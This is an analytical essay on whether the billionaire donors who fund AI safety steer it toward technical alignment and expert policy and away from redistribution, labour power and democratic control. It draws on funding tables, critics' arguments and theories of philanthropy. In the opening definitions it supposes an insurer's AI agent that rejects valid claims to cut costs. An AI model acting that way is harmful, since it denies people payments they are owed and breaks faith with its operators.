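# The charge that donor-funded AI safety favors technical fixes over redistribution and democracy

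## What the charge says, who makes it and who the donors are

AI safety is the research and policy field that tries to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including harm from systems that people can no longer control. The field grew on private donations, mostly from a handful of people with technology fortunes. Critics charge that these donors steered it toward making AI systems behave as intended and toward advice from policy experts, and away from wages, inequality and the public's say over AI. The critics say the donors did this because the neglected subjects threaten the donors' wealth and power, or at least conflict with their worldview.

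The charge combines three claims, and each can be true while the others are false. The allocation claim is that most of the money went to technical research and expert policy work. The cause claim is that the donors' interests or outlook explain that pattern. The value claim is that the pattern is unjust or undemocratic. A donor who funds only technical research because nobody else will fits the allocation claim but provides no evidence of self-interest. A donor with good motives may still be setting priorities that the public ought to set for itself.

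Self-interest and outlook are also different explanations for the giving. Donors driven by self-interest should avoid reforms that would hurt them, while donors driven by outlook should follow their philosophy even when it works against their interests. The self-interest version of the charge takes a critique of elite philanthropy that the journalist Anand Giridharadas made famous and applies it to AI.

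### The basic terms

Suppose an insurer replaces most of its claims staff with an AI agent, and the agent starts rejecting valid claims because that keeps costs down. Engineers could retrain the agent to do what the insurer intended. This kind of work is alignment research, and the retraining is a technical fix. Claims would be paid properly, but the former staff would still be out of work and the shareholders would keep the savings. A legislature could instead require insurers to test such agents and report failures. This is AI governance, which covers laws, standards, company rules and treaties.

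Neither remedy changes who gains. A tax on the insurer's profits that funds an income for the former employees would be redistribution, because it moves money after someone has earned it. Predistribution would have divided the gains differently from the start, for example by giving staff shares in the company or a legal right to bargain over the agent before the insurer adopted it. Democratic control means that the public or its representatives can forbid or limit the agent and the insurer has to obey. Surveying customers is only consultation if the insurer can ignore the results.

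Governance can overlap with predistribution, since a law that gives workers bargaining rights is both. We therefore can't judge the claim about how donors allocate money from the total granted for "AI policy" without checking what the policies were.

Not every transfer reduces inequality, either. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares proposals for an economy in which AI does most of the work. In its model, physical capital such as computing hardware and robots is scarce, so only policies that target the ownership of that capital, or the income from it, reduce inequality. A tax on the use of AI software does the least, because software is abundant and its share of output falls. The model also assumes that the AI is aligned with human aims, so the redistribution it supports depends on technical alignment work having succeeded.

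In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) treat economic reform as itself a safety measure. They argue that building advanced AI in an economy organized around growth raises social, environmental and existential risks together. Their remedies include treating AI as a commons, capping resource use and preferring tools to autonomous agents.

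### The donors

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna are by far the largest donors. They started a foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011. Its partnership with the charity evaluator GiveWell grew into Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The organization has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it funds. Its AI program began in 2016. By 2023 it had made $330 million in grants for the field, according to Campos and Schiff's scholarly history of AI safety philanthropy, *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*.

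People in AI safety still disagree about one of those grants, $30 million to OpenAI. Some think it helped OpenAI speed up the race they wanted to slow. Others reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some say over safety. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Coefficient said that by default it and Good Ventures keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in, and donate the equity to the Against Malaria Foundation. Coefficient's stated purpose is to keep its policy funding free of any financial interest in the companies affected. The rule removes one possible motive, but it doesn't cover the rest of the donors' wealth or change their outlook.

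Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began in 2019. Part-time evaluators recommend the grants and Tallinn pays for them. In 2025 they recommended $34.33 million across 88 grants. The main 2026 round totaled $63.13 million, and Moskovitz, who joined as a second funder, is paying $29.03 million of it. Tallinn's stated priorities include certification of data centers, speed limits on AI, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches.

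In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made a large gift to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn helped to found. The gift was worth $650 million and provided most of the institute's funding, according to the philosopher Alice Crary in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (2026). The institute ran the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development. Its grants to others are small compared with Buterin's gift. Manifund counts eight for 2025, totaling $7.08 million.

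In 2015 Elon Musk gave the new Future of Life Institute $10 million; Crary puts the total from Musk at $14 million. That year Musk also joined Sam Altman, Peter Thiel and others in a combined $1 billion commitment to OpenAI, then a pure nonprofit. Musk left OpenAI in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. A business interest is easier to see here than in the other three cases, though the gifts came eight years before xAI, and Manifund's list of current funders does not include Musk.

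### How much money there is

Manifund, an online grantmaking platform and a small funder, keeps a running table of thirteen AI safety funders. Its entries add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals count some dollars twice because funders give to one another, and much of the 2026 total is plans and guesses. These are the six largest entries:

| Funder | Where the money comes from | 2025 | Expected 2026 | What the 2026 figure rests on |
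|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | $409m | $1bn | Its own allocation to all catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m | Manifund's estimate; no list of AI safety grantees yet |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donors whom it advises | $60m | $200m | A target in hiring materials since taken down |
| Macroscopic | Not stated | $30m | $100m | A ceiling for all its causes, including animal welfare |
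| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen pooled donors | No figure | $100m | A plan; over $60m raised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz | $35m | $64m | Published recommendations, which may still change |

Even the firmer numbers are inexact. Coefficient's 2025 figure comes from its public grant lists, which leave out some large grants, so it is probably too low. The $1 billion for 2026 covers catastrophic risks, including engineered pandemics, so it is too high as a figure for AI alone. Manifund's table leaves out the Future of Life Institute and a pledge of computing power from the chipmaker Nvidia, valued at $250 million over five years.

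Still, the funding is concentrated. Coefficient alone accounts for about 72 percent of the 2025 total and a little over half of the 2026 one. Moskovitz also pays for nearly half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, so counting funders overstates the number of separate donors. Fortune (2025) reported a tally by the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt that puts donations from Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the FTX exchange, at more than $1 billion over the years. The investor and Trump adviser David Sacks cites Weiss-Blatt's work to support the opposite complaint, that this money buys too much regulation.

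The donor base may soon change. The Next Web reported an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff together hold about $370 billion in charitable assets. The value of those assets depends on the value of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models. Facebook and Skype fortunes depend on it much less, so the self-interest version of the cause claim would be stronger for the new donors than for the old ones.

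### The evidence on allocation

Few of the critics count grants. Müller and Spielkamp come closest in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 position statement by the advocacy organization AlgorithmWatch. They report that Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to safety research "focused on alignment". That is close to the $330 million that Campos and Schiff give for all of Open Philanthropy's grants to the field by 2023. Those grants also paid for conferences, fellowships, training and new organizations, which funders call field-building. AlgorithmWatch probably took a total for the whole field and labeled it alignment research.

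A weaker form of the claim holds despite the error. Campos and Schiff, who are far friendlier to the field, also find its philanthropy "unusually focused on technical, rather than social issues". But they describe a large shift toward policy and governance after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, as Open Philanthropy rapidly increased its grants in those areas, and a figure that stops in 2023 leaves out most of that shift.

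In a talk at Delft in April 2026, Crary separated AI safety more sharply from AI ethics, the study of harms such as biased algorithms, lost privacy, exploited workers and heavy energy use. Crary described AI safety as concerned only with a hypothetical rogue machine, which would exclude those harms. This overstates how narrow current grantmaking is. Macroscopic works on the misuse of AI, and the GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin lists concentration of power and international agreements among its subjects. On economic questions, however, Manifund's profiles of the thirteen funders support the critics. Only the OpenAI Foundation's profile mentions AI's economic effects, and the foundation is moving that work into a separate program, although a directory of AI safety funders will tend to miss anyone who pays for labor research under another name.

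### The evidence on cause

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who lost a post at Google in a dispute over a paper on large language models. At the event recorded in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru recalled hearing more than a decade earlier that Peter Thiel had told an effective altruism conference to put AI first. People with such views were then on the fringe of the field and easy to avoid. By the time of the event, Gebru said, they were "at the forefront of all of the funding", and Anthropic had received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists. Gebru complains that this money drives the race to build powerful AI and crowds out other researchers, but at most implies that it favors technical fixes over redistribution.

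In a 2024 paper, Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made the argument through a history of ideas. They group seven overlapping movements under the acronym TESCREAL, including effective altruism, transhumanism (which hopes to improve human beings through technology) and longtermism (the view that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions). According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, the paper argues that the ideals behind artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with human-level ability across most tasks) descend from Anglo-American eugenics. Gebru and Torres argue that the resulting systems centralize power while developers use the language of safety "to evade accountability". They also object that nobody can properly test a system for safety when its purpose is undefined.

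This claim is about outlook, and the evidence for it consists of texts and personal connections. Such evidence can show where an idea came from, but not that a particular donor chose alignment over labor policy because of it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) applies the accountability point to alignment research and adds the complaint that such work at companies often turns into product development. Companies have that incentive because they have something to sell, so the complaint does not automatically apply to a foundation.

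Crary's version of the charge concerns both the philosophy of effective altruism and the interests of its donors. Crary argues that effective altruism borrows from mainstream economics the habit of taking the existing system for granted, and from utilitarian ethics the habit of seeking the largest measurable return. Together these habits favor calculable improvements within the system over changes to it, and they flatter the very rich. Longtermism, Crary adds, launders the reputations of people who build AI by letting them count their business as charity. As evidence, Crary traces longtermist ideas to transhumanist mailing lists of the 1990s and points out that AI billionaires fund institutes whose philosophers they praise. Crary gives no breakdown of grants, so the claim that this philosophy shapes what donors fund remains an inference.

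Müller and Spielkamp make the interest argument most directly, writing that longtermism "conveniently focuses on risks that don't threaten current business models or investor returns." Some donor priorities fit that description, but Tallinn's do not. The speed limits, liability laws and off-switches he favors would cost AI companies money well before any catastrophe, and a pause would cost them more.

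Campos and Schiff offer a more modest mechanism. People who build AI and people who try to restrain it share friends and workplaces, which may make it harder for central organizations to fund anything too hostile to the industry. Campos and Schiff call the potential for conflicts of interest real but document no grant that a conflict stopped. Their history also suggests another explanation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford had framed the problem as technical years before Open Philanthropy began its AI program, so later donors amplified an existing emphasis. Thiel, however, was already the California institute's lead donor in its early period.

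Grantmakers give their own reasons for preferring experts to mass campaigns. In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, an Open Philanthropy staff member who writes as lukeprog credits most concrete progress on worst-case risks to dozens of people working behind the scenes for years, citing examples such as government AI safety institutes, export controls on chips and a draft European code of practice. If this is right, a donor with no stake in the outcome would have made many of the same grants, though one would also expect a funder of behind-the-scenes work to believe it.

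### The evidence on value

AlgorithmWatch argues that treating superintelligence as inevitable harms public debate, because people stop discussing which AI systems they want and who should build them, and discuss only how to align what is coming. Müller and Spielkamp also cite an Open Philanthropy fellowship as a channel of influence. It placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI. This shows that the fellowship provided access, but not what Katz advised or whether Heinrich would have acted differently without the advice.

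Crary objects more broadly to any private money in public argument, and the remedy is to keep that money out of journalism, politics and education. The objection would hold even if donors had funded unions, and it would also apply to foundations that pay for AI ethics.

The strength of the charge depends largely on how likely a catastrophe is. Müller and Spielkamp accept that long-term risks deserve attention, but they object to the arithmetic in which a 1 percent chance of affecting countless future generations outweighs any harm to people now alive. A defender of the donors can drop that arithmetic and still put loss of control first if the danger falls on people already living. Crary doubts that language models will become agents at all, which would defeat this reply, but that part of the talk has aged badly. In July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies circulated a letter, *Pacing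 the Frontier*, which warned that leading companies may be close to automating AI research. It drew more than 1,300 signatures.

The left-wing press of 2026 mostly accuses companies. Higdon (2026), in *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech's Current Harms*, accuses the industry of using grand visions to hide weak finances and deflect demands for regulation. Ringer (2026), in *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations*, says executives are turning fear to their advantage. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, attacks AI companies for deploying dangerous technology without the people's consent. Vanden Heuvel and Nichols (2026), in *The Nation Is Siding With Humanity*, ask whether billionaires or citizens and their representatives will define AI. These are value claims about corporate power, and they apply to the donors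 only if one first shows that donors and companies want the same things.

Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, comes closest to showing that the charge is true. Scott compares *Pacing the Frontier*, which two AI-policy nonprofits supported, with an industry letter favoring freely downloadable models. Scott argues that both the restraint proposed in the first and the wide adoption proposed in the second would leave ownership unchanged. Government-backed pacing could also make a few companies indispensable to writing the rules that bind them. This is a prediction about a proposal, and it would be wrong if a legislature wrote the rules without those companies.

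The critics disagree about what donors should have funded instead. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed partly nationalizing the largest AI companies. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) rejects the plan from the left, arguing that AI is a weapon for cheapening labor and would remain one under public ownership. In Common Dreams, a longtime organizer asks unions, climate groups and civil-rights groups to make democratic control of AI "a central demand". A donor who accepted the whole charge would still have to choose among public ownership, power for workers over how employers use AI, and a public right to refuse AI.

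## The win-win argument and what would count against it

The claim that self-interest steered AI safety donors comes from a wider argument about how rich people give. The popular form of that argument depends on donors' interests, but academic forms would apply even to a donor with no interests at stake.

### Giridharadas and the win-win condition

In *Winners Take All* (2018), Giridharadas argues that the global elite tries to change the world in ways that preserve the status quo and obscure its part in causing the problems. He starts with income figures, which appear in an extract published by Barnes & Noble. Since 1980, the average pretax income of the top tenth of Americans has doubled and that of the top 0.001 percent has risen more than sevenfold, while the average for the bottom half has hardly changed. Some who did well in those decades now want to help those who did not, and Giridharadas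 asks what kinds of help they are willing to consider.

In Fortune's summary of the argument, benefactors are happy to help so long as the result is a "win-win", meaning that they don't suffer from higher taxes or from policies that restrain them. A software founder could meet this condition by paying for a coding school in a poor district, but not by campaigning for a wealth tax to fund the district's ordinary schools.

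The argument doesn't depend on bad faith. Giridharadas uses the name MarketWorld for businesspeople and their allies in charity, academia, the media, government and think tanks who want to do well and do good at the same time. They have their own conferences and "thought leaders", whom the winners reward for describing change in terms that suit the winners. Nobody has to censor a thinker who proposes taxing the donors, because the invitations and grants go to someone else.

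According to Giridharadas, this kind of giving calms public anger, improves the winners' image and "crowds out public solutions that would solve problems for everyone". He also accepts that it saves lives, so a list of good grants doesn't rebut him. Stronger counterevidence would be a donor who funds reforms that reduce their own wealth or control, or evidence that no public solution was crowded out. AI safety fits part of this account poorly, because donors who fund warnings about human extinction are hardly calming the public. The more serious possibility is that their giving crowds out public solutions.

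### Reich and Saunders-Hastings on donor power

In *Just Giving* (2018), the political philosopher Rob Reich asks why a democracy should permit large private foundations, and even subsidize them. A foundation turns private wealth into influence over public matters. Voters can't remove its trustees, it has no customers to lose, and it can last forever. Because donors can deduct their gifts, other taxpayers cover part of the cost. Reich concludes that big philanthropy is an exercise of power, and that citizens should scrutinize it before they feel grateful for it.

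Reich doesn't want to abolish foundations, though. The best defense he finds for them is that they can pay for slow, risky experiments. Companies avoid such work because it earns nothing, and politicians avoid it because the results arrive after the next election. When an experiment succeeds, the public can decide whether to adopt it. Early AI safety research fits this defense well, since its benefits were distant and hardly anyone else would fund it. The defense is weaker when a donor funds both the experiment and the people who advise legislators to adopt it, because the donor then influences a decision that was supposed to be the public's.

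In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), the political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings judges philanthropy by the relations it creates between people who ought to be political equals. Donors can wrong the public by settling questions that citizens were entitled to settle together. They can also treat recipients paternalistically, by deciding for them what is good for them. Good results don't cancel either wrong. Suppose a legislature with no AI experts of its own relies on a foundation's experts to design a licensing scheme for AI, and the scheme works. Giridharadas would ask who profits from the scheme, but on Saunders-Hastings's view the legislature's dependence is a problem regardless of who profits.

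Evidence that a donor acted against self-interest therefore counts against Giridharadas's argument but does not weaken Reich and Saunders-Hastings's objection. It may even strengthen their objection, since a donor who wants to reshape an industry is seeking more power than one who only wants to protect investments.

### The argument in five steps

Applied to AI safety, the win-win argument runs like this:

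1. Donors choose which problems the field studies.
2. Donors prefer remedies that leave their wealth and control intact.
3. So their money goes to technical research and expert policy work.
4. The money shapes the field, including what its members believe and what they tell governments.
5. Redistribution, labor power and democratic control lose by it.

Grant lists can show where the money went, but not whether donors were protecting themselves.

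### Who chooses the problems

Donors to AI safety do choose what to fund, and little corrects them when they choose badly. Campos and Schiff point out that an extinction happens only once, so grantmakers have no past cases to learn from. An environmental funder can measure water quality or carbon dioxide, but an AI safety funder has to rely on indirect signs of progress. Which signs matter depends on the funder's own theory of where the danger lies, so donors' beliefs probably influence funding more than in most charitable fields.

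The best reply is that donors no longer decide alone what alignment researchers work on. Campos and Schiff describe a shift of power toward AI companies after 2022, because only the largest companies had the data and computing infrastructure that leading research required and could pay the salaries. Those companies now decide much of what alignment researchers work on. On this view, the charge that donors set the agenda applies only to nonprofits, policy groups and academics who depend on grants, but that won't reassure anyone who worries that rich people set it.

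### Whether donors protect their own wealth

The simplest alternative to self-interest is that the donors sincerely fear extinction. Shazeda Ahmed, a UCLA researcher and critic of the field, says in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Overthink, that most of the people she has interviewed are "very earnest". But they work in the field and mostly don't fund it, and people can sound earnest without giving anything up. Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. Campos and Schiff give the example of Lightcone Infrastructure, a central organization in the field, which closed one of its core programs partly because the program might have been helping to speed up AI.

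Sincerity doesn't settle the matter, however, since MarketWorld is full of sincere people. Sincerity explains why a donor gives to AI safety, but not why the donor prefers one remedy to another. Someone can honestly fear extinction and still find that the remedies that spare his property sound more reasonable.

Even Émile Torres, a fierce critic of the field, doubts that money is the main motive. Torres told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that profit explains most of what companies in other industries do, but perhaps half or less of what the leading AI companies do, and that ideology explains the rest. If that is right, financial interest should explain even less of what a foundation does, since it has no products to sell. Ahmed's complaint on Overthink is also about outlook. In Ahmed's view, the AI safety community assumes that companies will go on selling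 AI everywhere and so rules out some remedies, including not using AI for certain tasks.

#### Does control have to come first?

Donors can also defend their priorities by arguing that work on control should come first, because nobody can share the gains from AI that has escaped human control.

A small calculation shows when this is a good argument. Let *p* be the chance that people keep control of advanced AI, and *g* the chance that, if they do, its gains are widely shared. Give a world with both control and sharing a value of 1, and a world that has lost control a value of 0. A world where people keep control but a few owners keep the gains is worth *v*, somewhere in between. The expected value is then:

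*p* × [*g* + (1 − *g*) × *v*]

Raising the chance of control by one percentage point adds *g* + (1 − *g*)*v* points of value. Raising the chance of sharing by one percentage point adds *p*(1 − *v*). Take *p* = 0.9 and *g* = 0.2, purely as an illustration:

| Value of a controlled but unequal world (*v*) | Gain from one more point of control | Gain from one more point of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.18 |
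| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.81 |

With these numbers, the two are equally worthwhile when *v* is about 0.41, if a point of each costs the same. So two people can agree on the risk of losing control and still disagree about grants, because one thinks narrowly owned AI would be tolerable and the other thinks it would be a disaster. A billionaire may well find such a world easier to live with than a warehouse worker would, so a donor's position can bias their giving even if they aren't thinking about profit.

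Some work on sharing AI's gains may also need to happen before alignment researchers have finished. Workers can threaten to strike only while employers need them, so if AI replaces much of their labor, bargaining rights won after that point will be worth less.

#### Does safety regulation cost the donors?

Giridharadas's condition covers restraints as well as taxes, so a donor who funds campaigns to license AI companies, make them liable or slow them down seems to break it. This is good evidence against self-interest if the donor has large AI holdings, but weak evidence otherwise. AI rules would affect a Facebook or Skype fortune only to the extent that its owner has invested in AI, while a general wealth tax would apply to all of it.

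On Overthink, Ahmed says that the people who want to stop AI development until proper safeguards exist are not particularly well funded, as one would expect if donors were acting in their own interest. Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause, is a large exception.

### Neglectedness and the other funders

Effective altruists tend to choose causes by asking how important a problem is, how much progress is possible and how neglected it is. Ahmed recalls that 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization in the movement, used to present AI safety as the neglected problem and AI ethics as the one everybody was already working on. If that was true, donors had a reason other than protecting wealth to leave labor and democracy to others.

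The reasoning is about what a grant changes. Campos and Schiff illustrate it with a researcher called Alice. If ten other teams are pursuing the same line of work, a grant to Alice achieves little, because one of them would probably have found her results anyway. Donors often extend this to whole fields by assuming that each doubling of a field's budget buys about the same amount of progress. An extra $1 million doubles a field that gets $1 million a year, but adds only 0.1 percent to one that gets $1 billion. The value of an extra dollar is then proportional to

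(importance × tractability) ÷ money already spent,

where tractability means how much progress a given percentage increase in spending would bring.

In 2017 the formula favored AI safety. According to *Building the field of AI safety*, an effective altruism guide, only a few dozen people then worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI. By 2025 there were over a thousand. The formula now works against the donors, because one more person adds about a thirtieth as much in a field thirty times larger. Donors can answer that importance and tractability have also risen, because the danger is closer and researchers now have powerful systems to experiment on. Ahmed thinks AI safety is no longer neglected.

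#### Humanity AI

The best support for the claim that other funders will look after labor and democracy came in October 2025, when ten American foundations launched Humanity AI, a coalition that committed $500 million over five years. The ten include Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar Network and Packard. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists five priorities: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labor and the economy, and security. Each foundation promised grants in at least one of these areas. The foundations make some grants through a pooled fund and others from their own budgets.

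The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* described the pooled fund's first grants in May 2026, which totaled only $8 million. Ten organizations got $500,000 each, among them the AI Now Institute, TechEquity and Gebru's institute, DAIR. The other $3 million went to AI Civics, a project led by the research institute Data & Society, which will begin with community discussions in libraries about how people could have a voice in AI. The foundations say that the grants cover workers' rights, but only the descriptions of the AI Now and TechEquity grants, which total $1 million, mention labor or widely shared prosperity.

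The remaining $10 million is closer to what the critics want. Humanity AI (2026) invited applications for it in September, with a deadline of October 21. Its *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) offers $75,000 to $1 million for projects on education, labor or culture that the affected communities lead. It excludes research-only projects. Its examples include workers organizing for enforceable standards on AI at work, and a coalition of workers challenging AI surveillance by employers.

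This only partly vindicates the donors who left such work to others. Humanity AI's $500 million over five years averages $100 million a year, less than a fifth of Manifund's 2025 total for AI safety funders, and it also has to cover schools and the arts. On these figures, the neglectedness formula now gives donors a reason to look hard at labor and democracy. But the comparison depends heavily on what one includes. A defender could also count unions, labor ministries and university economists, and a critic could then add the AI companies' own safety teams to the other side. The timing also weakens the donors' defense. Open Philanthropy's AI program began nine years before Humanity AI existed, so its staff could have had only a general expectation that someone else would pay.

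Humanity AI also counts against a sweeping version of the win-win argument. Omidyar Network's money comes from eBay and the Packard Foundation's from Hewlett-Packard, so technology fortunes can fund worker organizing. But the coalition's stated aim for labor is for AI to enhance people's work rather than replace them. An employer could endorse that aim without paying more tax or giving up any ownership, and Giridharadas might well call it another win-win.

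Coefficient has made a smaller move toward economic questions. fundsforNGOs' *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* (2026) lists a Coefficient call offering $10 million to $30 million for projects that improve health and economic outcomes in a world reshaped by AI. The maximum of $30 million equals 3 percent of Coefficient's 2026 allocation to catastrophic risks. The call may not fund redistribution, since growth can also improve economic outcomes.

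### How money and community shaped the field

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the people around AI safety build and maintain their community. Ahmed told Hendrix that the project began in 2022, when Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund was putting large sums into what had been a small, tightly knit group. The researchers examined four of the group's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They treated the group as an "epistemic community", meaning people who share values and methods of producing knowledge.

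The paper concludes that the four activities reinforce one another. In its opening scenario, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends free time reading safety papers on the community's forums. Members then spread through companies, universities and policy organizations, which gives their ideas a lasting place in public debate.

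Money brings in people who don't share the funders' ideas. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors used Future Fund grants to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching, and saw the money as an ordinary grant without looking into the worldview behind it. Ahmed also reports forum posts that advised people to play down a project's links to effective altruism, and contrasts this with the disclosures expected when the tobacco industry funds research. If it is hard to see who the funders are and what they want, outsiders can't easily allow for their influence.

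The study is better evidence of how the community works than of what the money caused. It deliberately leaves parallel communities such as AI ethics largely aside, so it can't show whether AI safety is unusually closed or unusually dependent on its funders. It also describes four activities without showing what the same people would have studied without the grants. The review process was friendlier than usual. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the special issue of *First Monday* in which the paper appeared, told Hendrix that its contributors reviewed one another's work because reviewers elsewhere had called some of the papers too negative or too sweeping about a community. Burrell and Metcalf think those reviewers were protecting computer science from criticism. They may be right, but good reviewers also often object to sweeping claims.

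The fall of FTX is a rough test of how much one donor's money mattered. The Future Fund dissolved after FTX went bankrupt in 2022, yet by 2024 Ahmed found the community "bigger than ever". The ideas may no longer have needed any particular donor, or other donors may have filled the gap. Campos and Schiff say it is hard to overstate the effect of Open Philanthropy's funding, which let the foundation express its strategy and ideology through many channels. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. Researchers there have no university salary to fall back on when a grant ends, which probably gives funders more influence.

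### What the other remedies lose

Labor and democracy groups lost money to AI safety only if its donors would otherwise have funded them. That seems doubtful, because a donor who follows effective altruism and had never worried about AI would more likely have funded malaria nets.

A loss of attention is easier to believe. Ahmed told Hendrix that when policymakers call in people to talk about speculative risks, they lose time for problems whose solutions they could test now. Legislators' time is limited, but Campos and Schiff find that the AI ethics movement has been unusually successful at winning policy attention for an emerging technology, and that government AI strategies very commonly include long sections on ethics. These sections aren't binding, so they show only that ethics stayed on the agenda. Alarm about catastrophe might even help the other causes, if it leads voters to distrust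 AI companies and support workplace rules as well. Showing crowding out in a given case would require evidence such as a labor bill that sponsors dropped to make room for a safety bill.

### What each explanation predicts

Donors' self-interest and the field's neglectedness both predict heavy spending on alignment research in 2017, when it threatened no donor's fortune and few others would fund it. Their predictions differ when a neglected remedy would hurt the donor, and when a remedy harmless to the donor already has plenty of money.

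| Grants or events | If donors' interests explain the giving | If neglectedness explains the giving |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research, as AI companies spend more on it | Grants continue, since they cost donors no wealth or control | Grants move to work that companies won't fund |
| Rules that would lower the value of a donor's own holdings | Little or no money | Money where few others pay and progress looks possible |
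| Wealth taxes or shared ownership of AI | Little money, even if nobody else pays | Money if funders are few and progress looks possible |
| Labor and democracy work, as other foundations enter | Grants stay low whatever the others spend | Grants rise if the others' money proves small, and fall if it proves large |
| A donor gives away all AI shares | More support for rules that hurt AI companies | No change |

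## Coefficient Giving's AI grants, sorted by purpose

Coefficient Giving provides more than half of the money in Manifund's table of AI safety funders, so the allocation claim depends mostly on its grants. These grants fund a lot of technical research and training, as well as policy work whose total cost is hard to determine. Of the 32 grants sorted below, none is clearly for labor policy, redistribution or democratic control.

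### What the totals cover

Coefficient has published several overlapping totals for its AI giving, and Manifund has added up the grants on its public list:

| Year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $46m | Technical safety research |
| 2024 | $168m | Technical safety, security and field-building |
| 2025 | $157m | Technical safety research, in more than 200 grants |
| 2025 | $351m | Technical safety, security and field-building |
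| 2025 | $324.3m | The 189 grants on the public list of the main AI fund |
| 2026 | Over $1bn | Technical safety, security and field-building, as projected in September |
| 2026 | $240.6m | The 75 grants on the public list by November 1 |

The figures for technical research come from Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The combined totals for the three kinds of work come from *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a Coefficient Giving post by the head of that grantmaking.

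The 2025 figures seem inconsistent. Technical research alone accounts for more than 200 grants, but the list for the whole fund has only 189. The $351 million for three kinds of work is also more than the $324.3 million for the entire fund, which pays for governance too.

One reason is that Coefficient leaves some grants off the list. Manifund found three large ones missing in 2026: $160 million for the new alignment research organization Resolution, more than $70 million for the research lab Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Together they are worth about as much as all 75 grants on the 2026 list. If governance groups received a fifth of the listed money, or about $48 million, counting the three missing grants would cut their share to a tenth.

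Coefficient also files some AI grants under other headings. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, put research scholarships from AI Safety Argentina under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", so anyone who filters the records for AI will miss them. Dates and labels can also change later. Over two weeks in September 2026, the 2025 total for a second fund, which covers catastrophic risks more broadly, fell from $97 million to $85 million. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* judged the 2025 data too noisy to support conclusions because it depends so much on when each organization publishes its grants.

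These problems make any percentage uncertain. The $157 million for technical research equals 48 percent of the listed AI fund, 45 percent of Coefficient's own $351 million, or 38 percent of the $409 million that Manifund gets by adding the second fund. The 45 percent figure is the best, since both of its numbers come from Coefficient and include unlisted grants. But Coefficient doesn't name governance among the kinds of work in the $351 million. If it counts governance separately, technical research received less than 45 percent of all its AI money. Technical research in the narrow sense was therefore probably the largest item in 2025, but less than half of the total.

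The post also suggests that the $1 billion figure for 2026 is more likely too low than too high as an estimate of Coefficient's AI giving, contrary to what Manifund's description implied. Coefficient expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, security and field-building, and separately reports more than $150 million for biosecurity so far this year.

All these figures are commitments, and many of the grants run for several years. For example, Coefficient's grant to the research organization FAR.AI is $28.7 million over three years, or about $9.6 million a year. Nirit Weiss-Blatt's October 2026 map of the field's funding comes to $2.879 billion, but that is also not a tally of money spent, and it can't be used to calculate Coefficient's share.

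### How the giving has changed

In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million to technical safety, security and field-building, more than the $330 million it had given the whole field by 2023.

At first the money went mainly to training programs and young research centers. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a summer program that some Stanford students were running as a side project. The program became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which has grown from a first cohort of five fellows to several cohorts a year of around 100 people each. Open Philanthropy gave it another $23.6 million in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the grant record, *MATS Research — General Support*, but the wiki marks that copy as having failed a source check.

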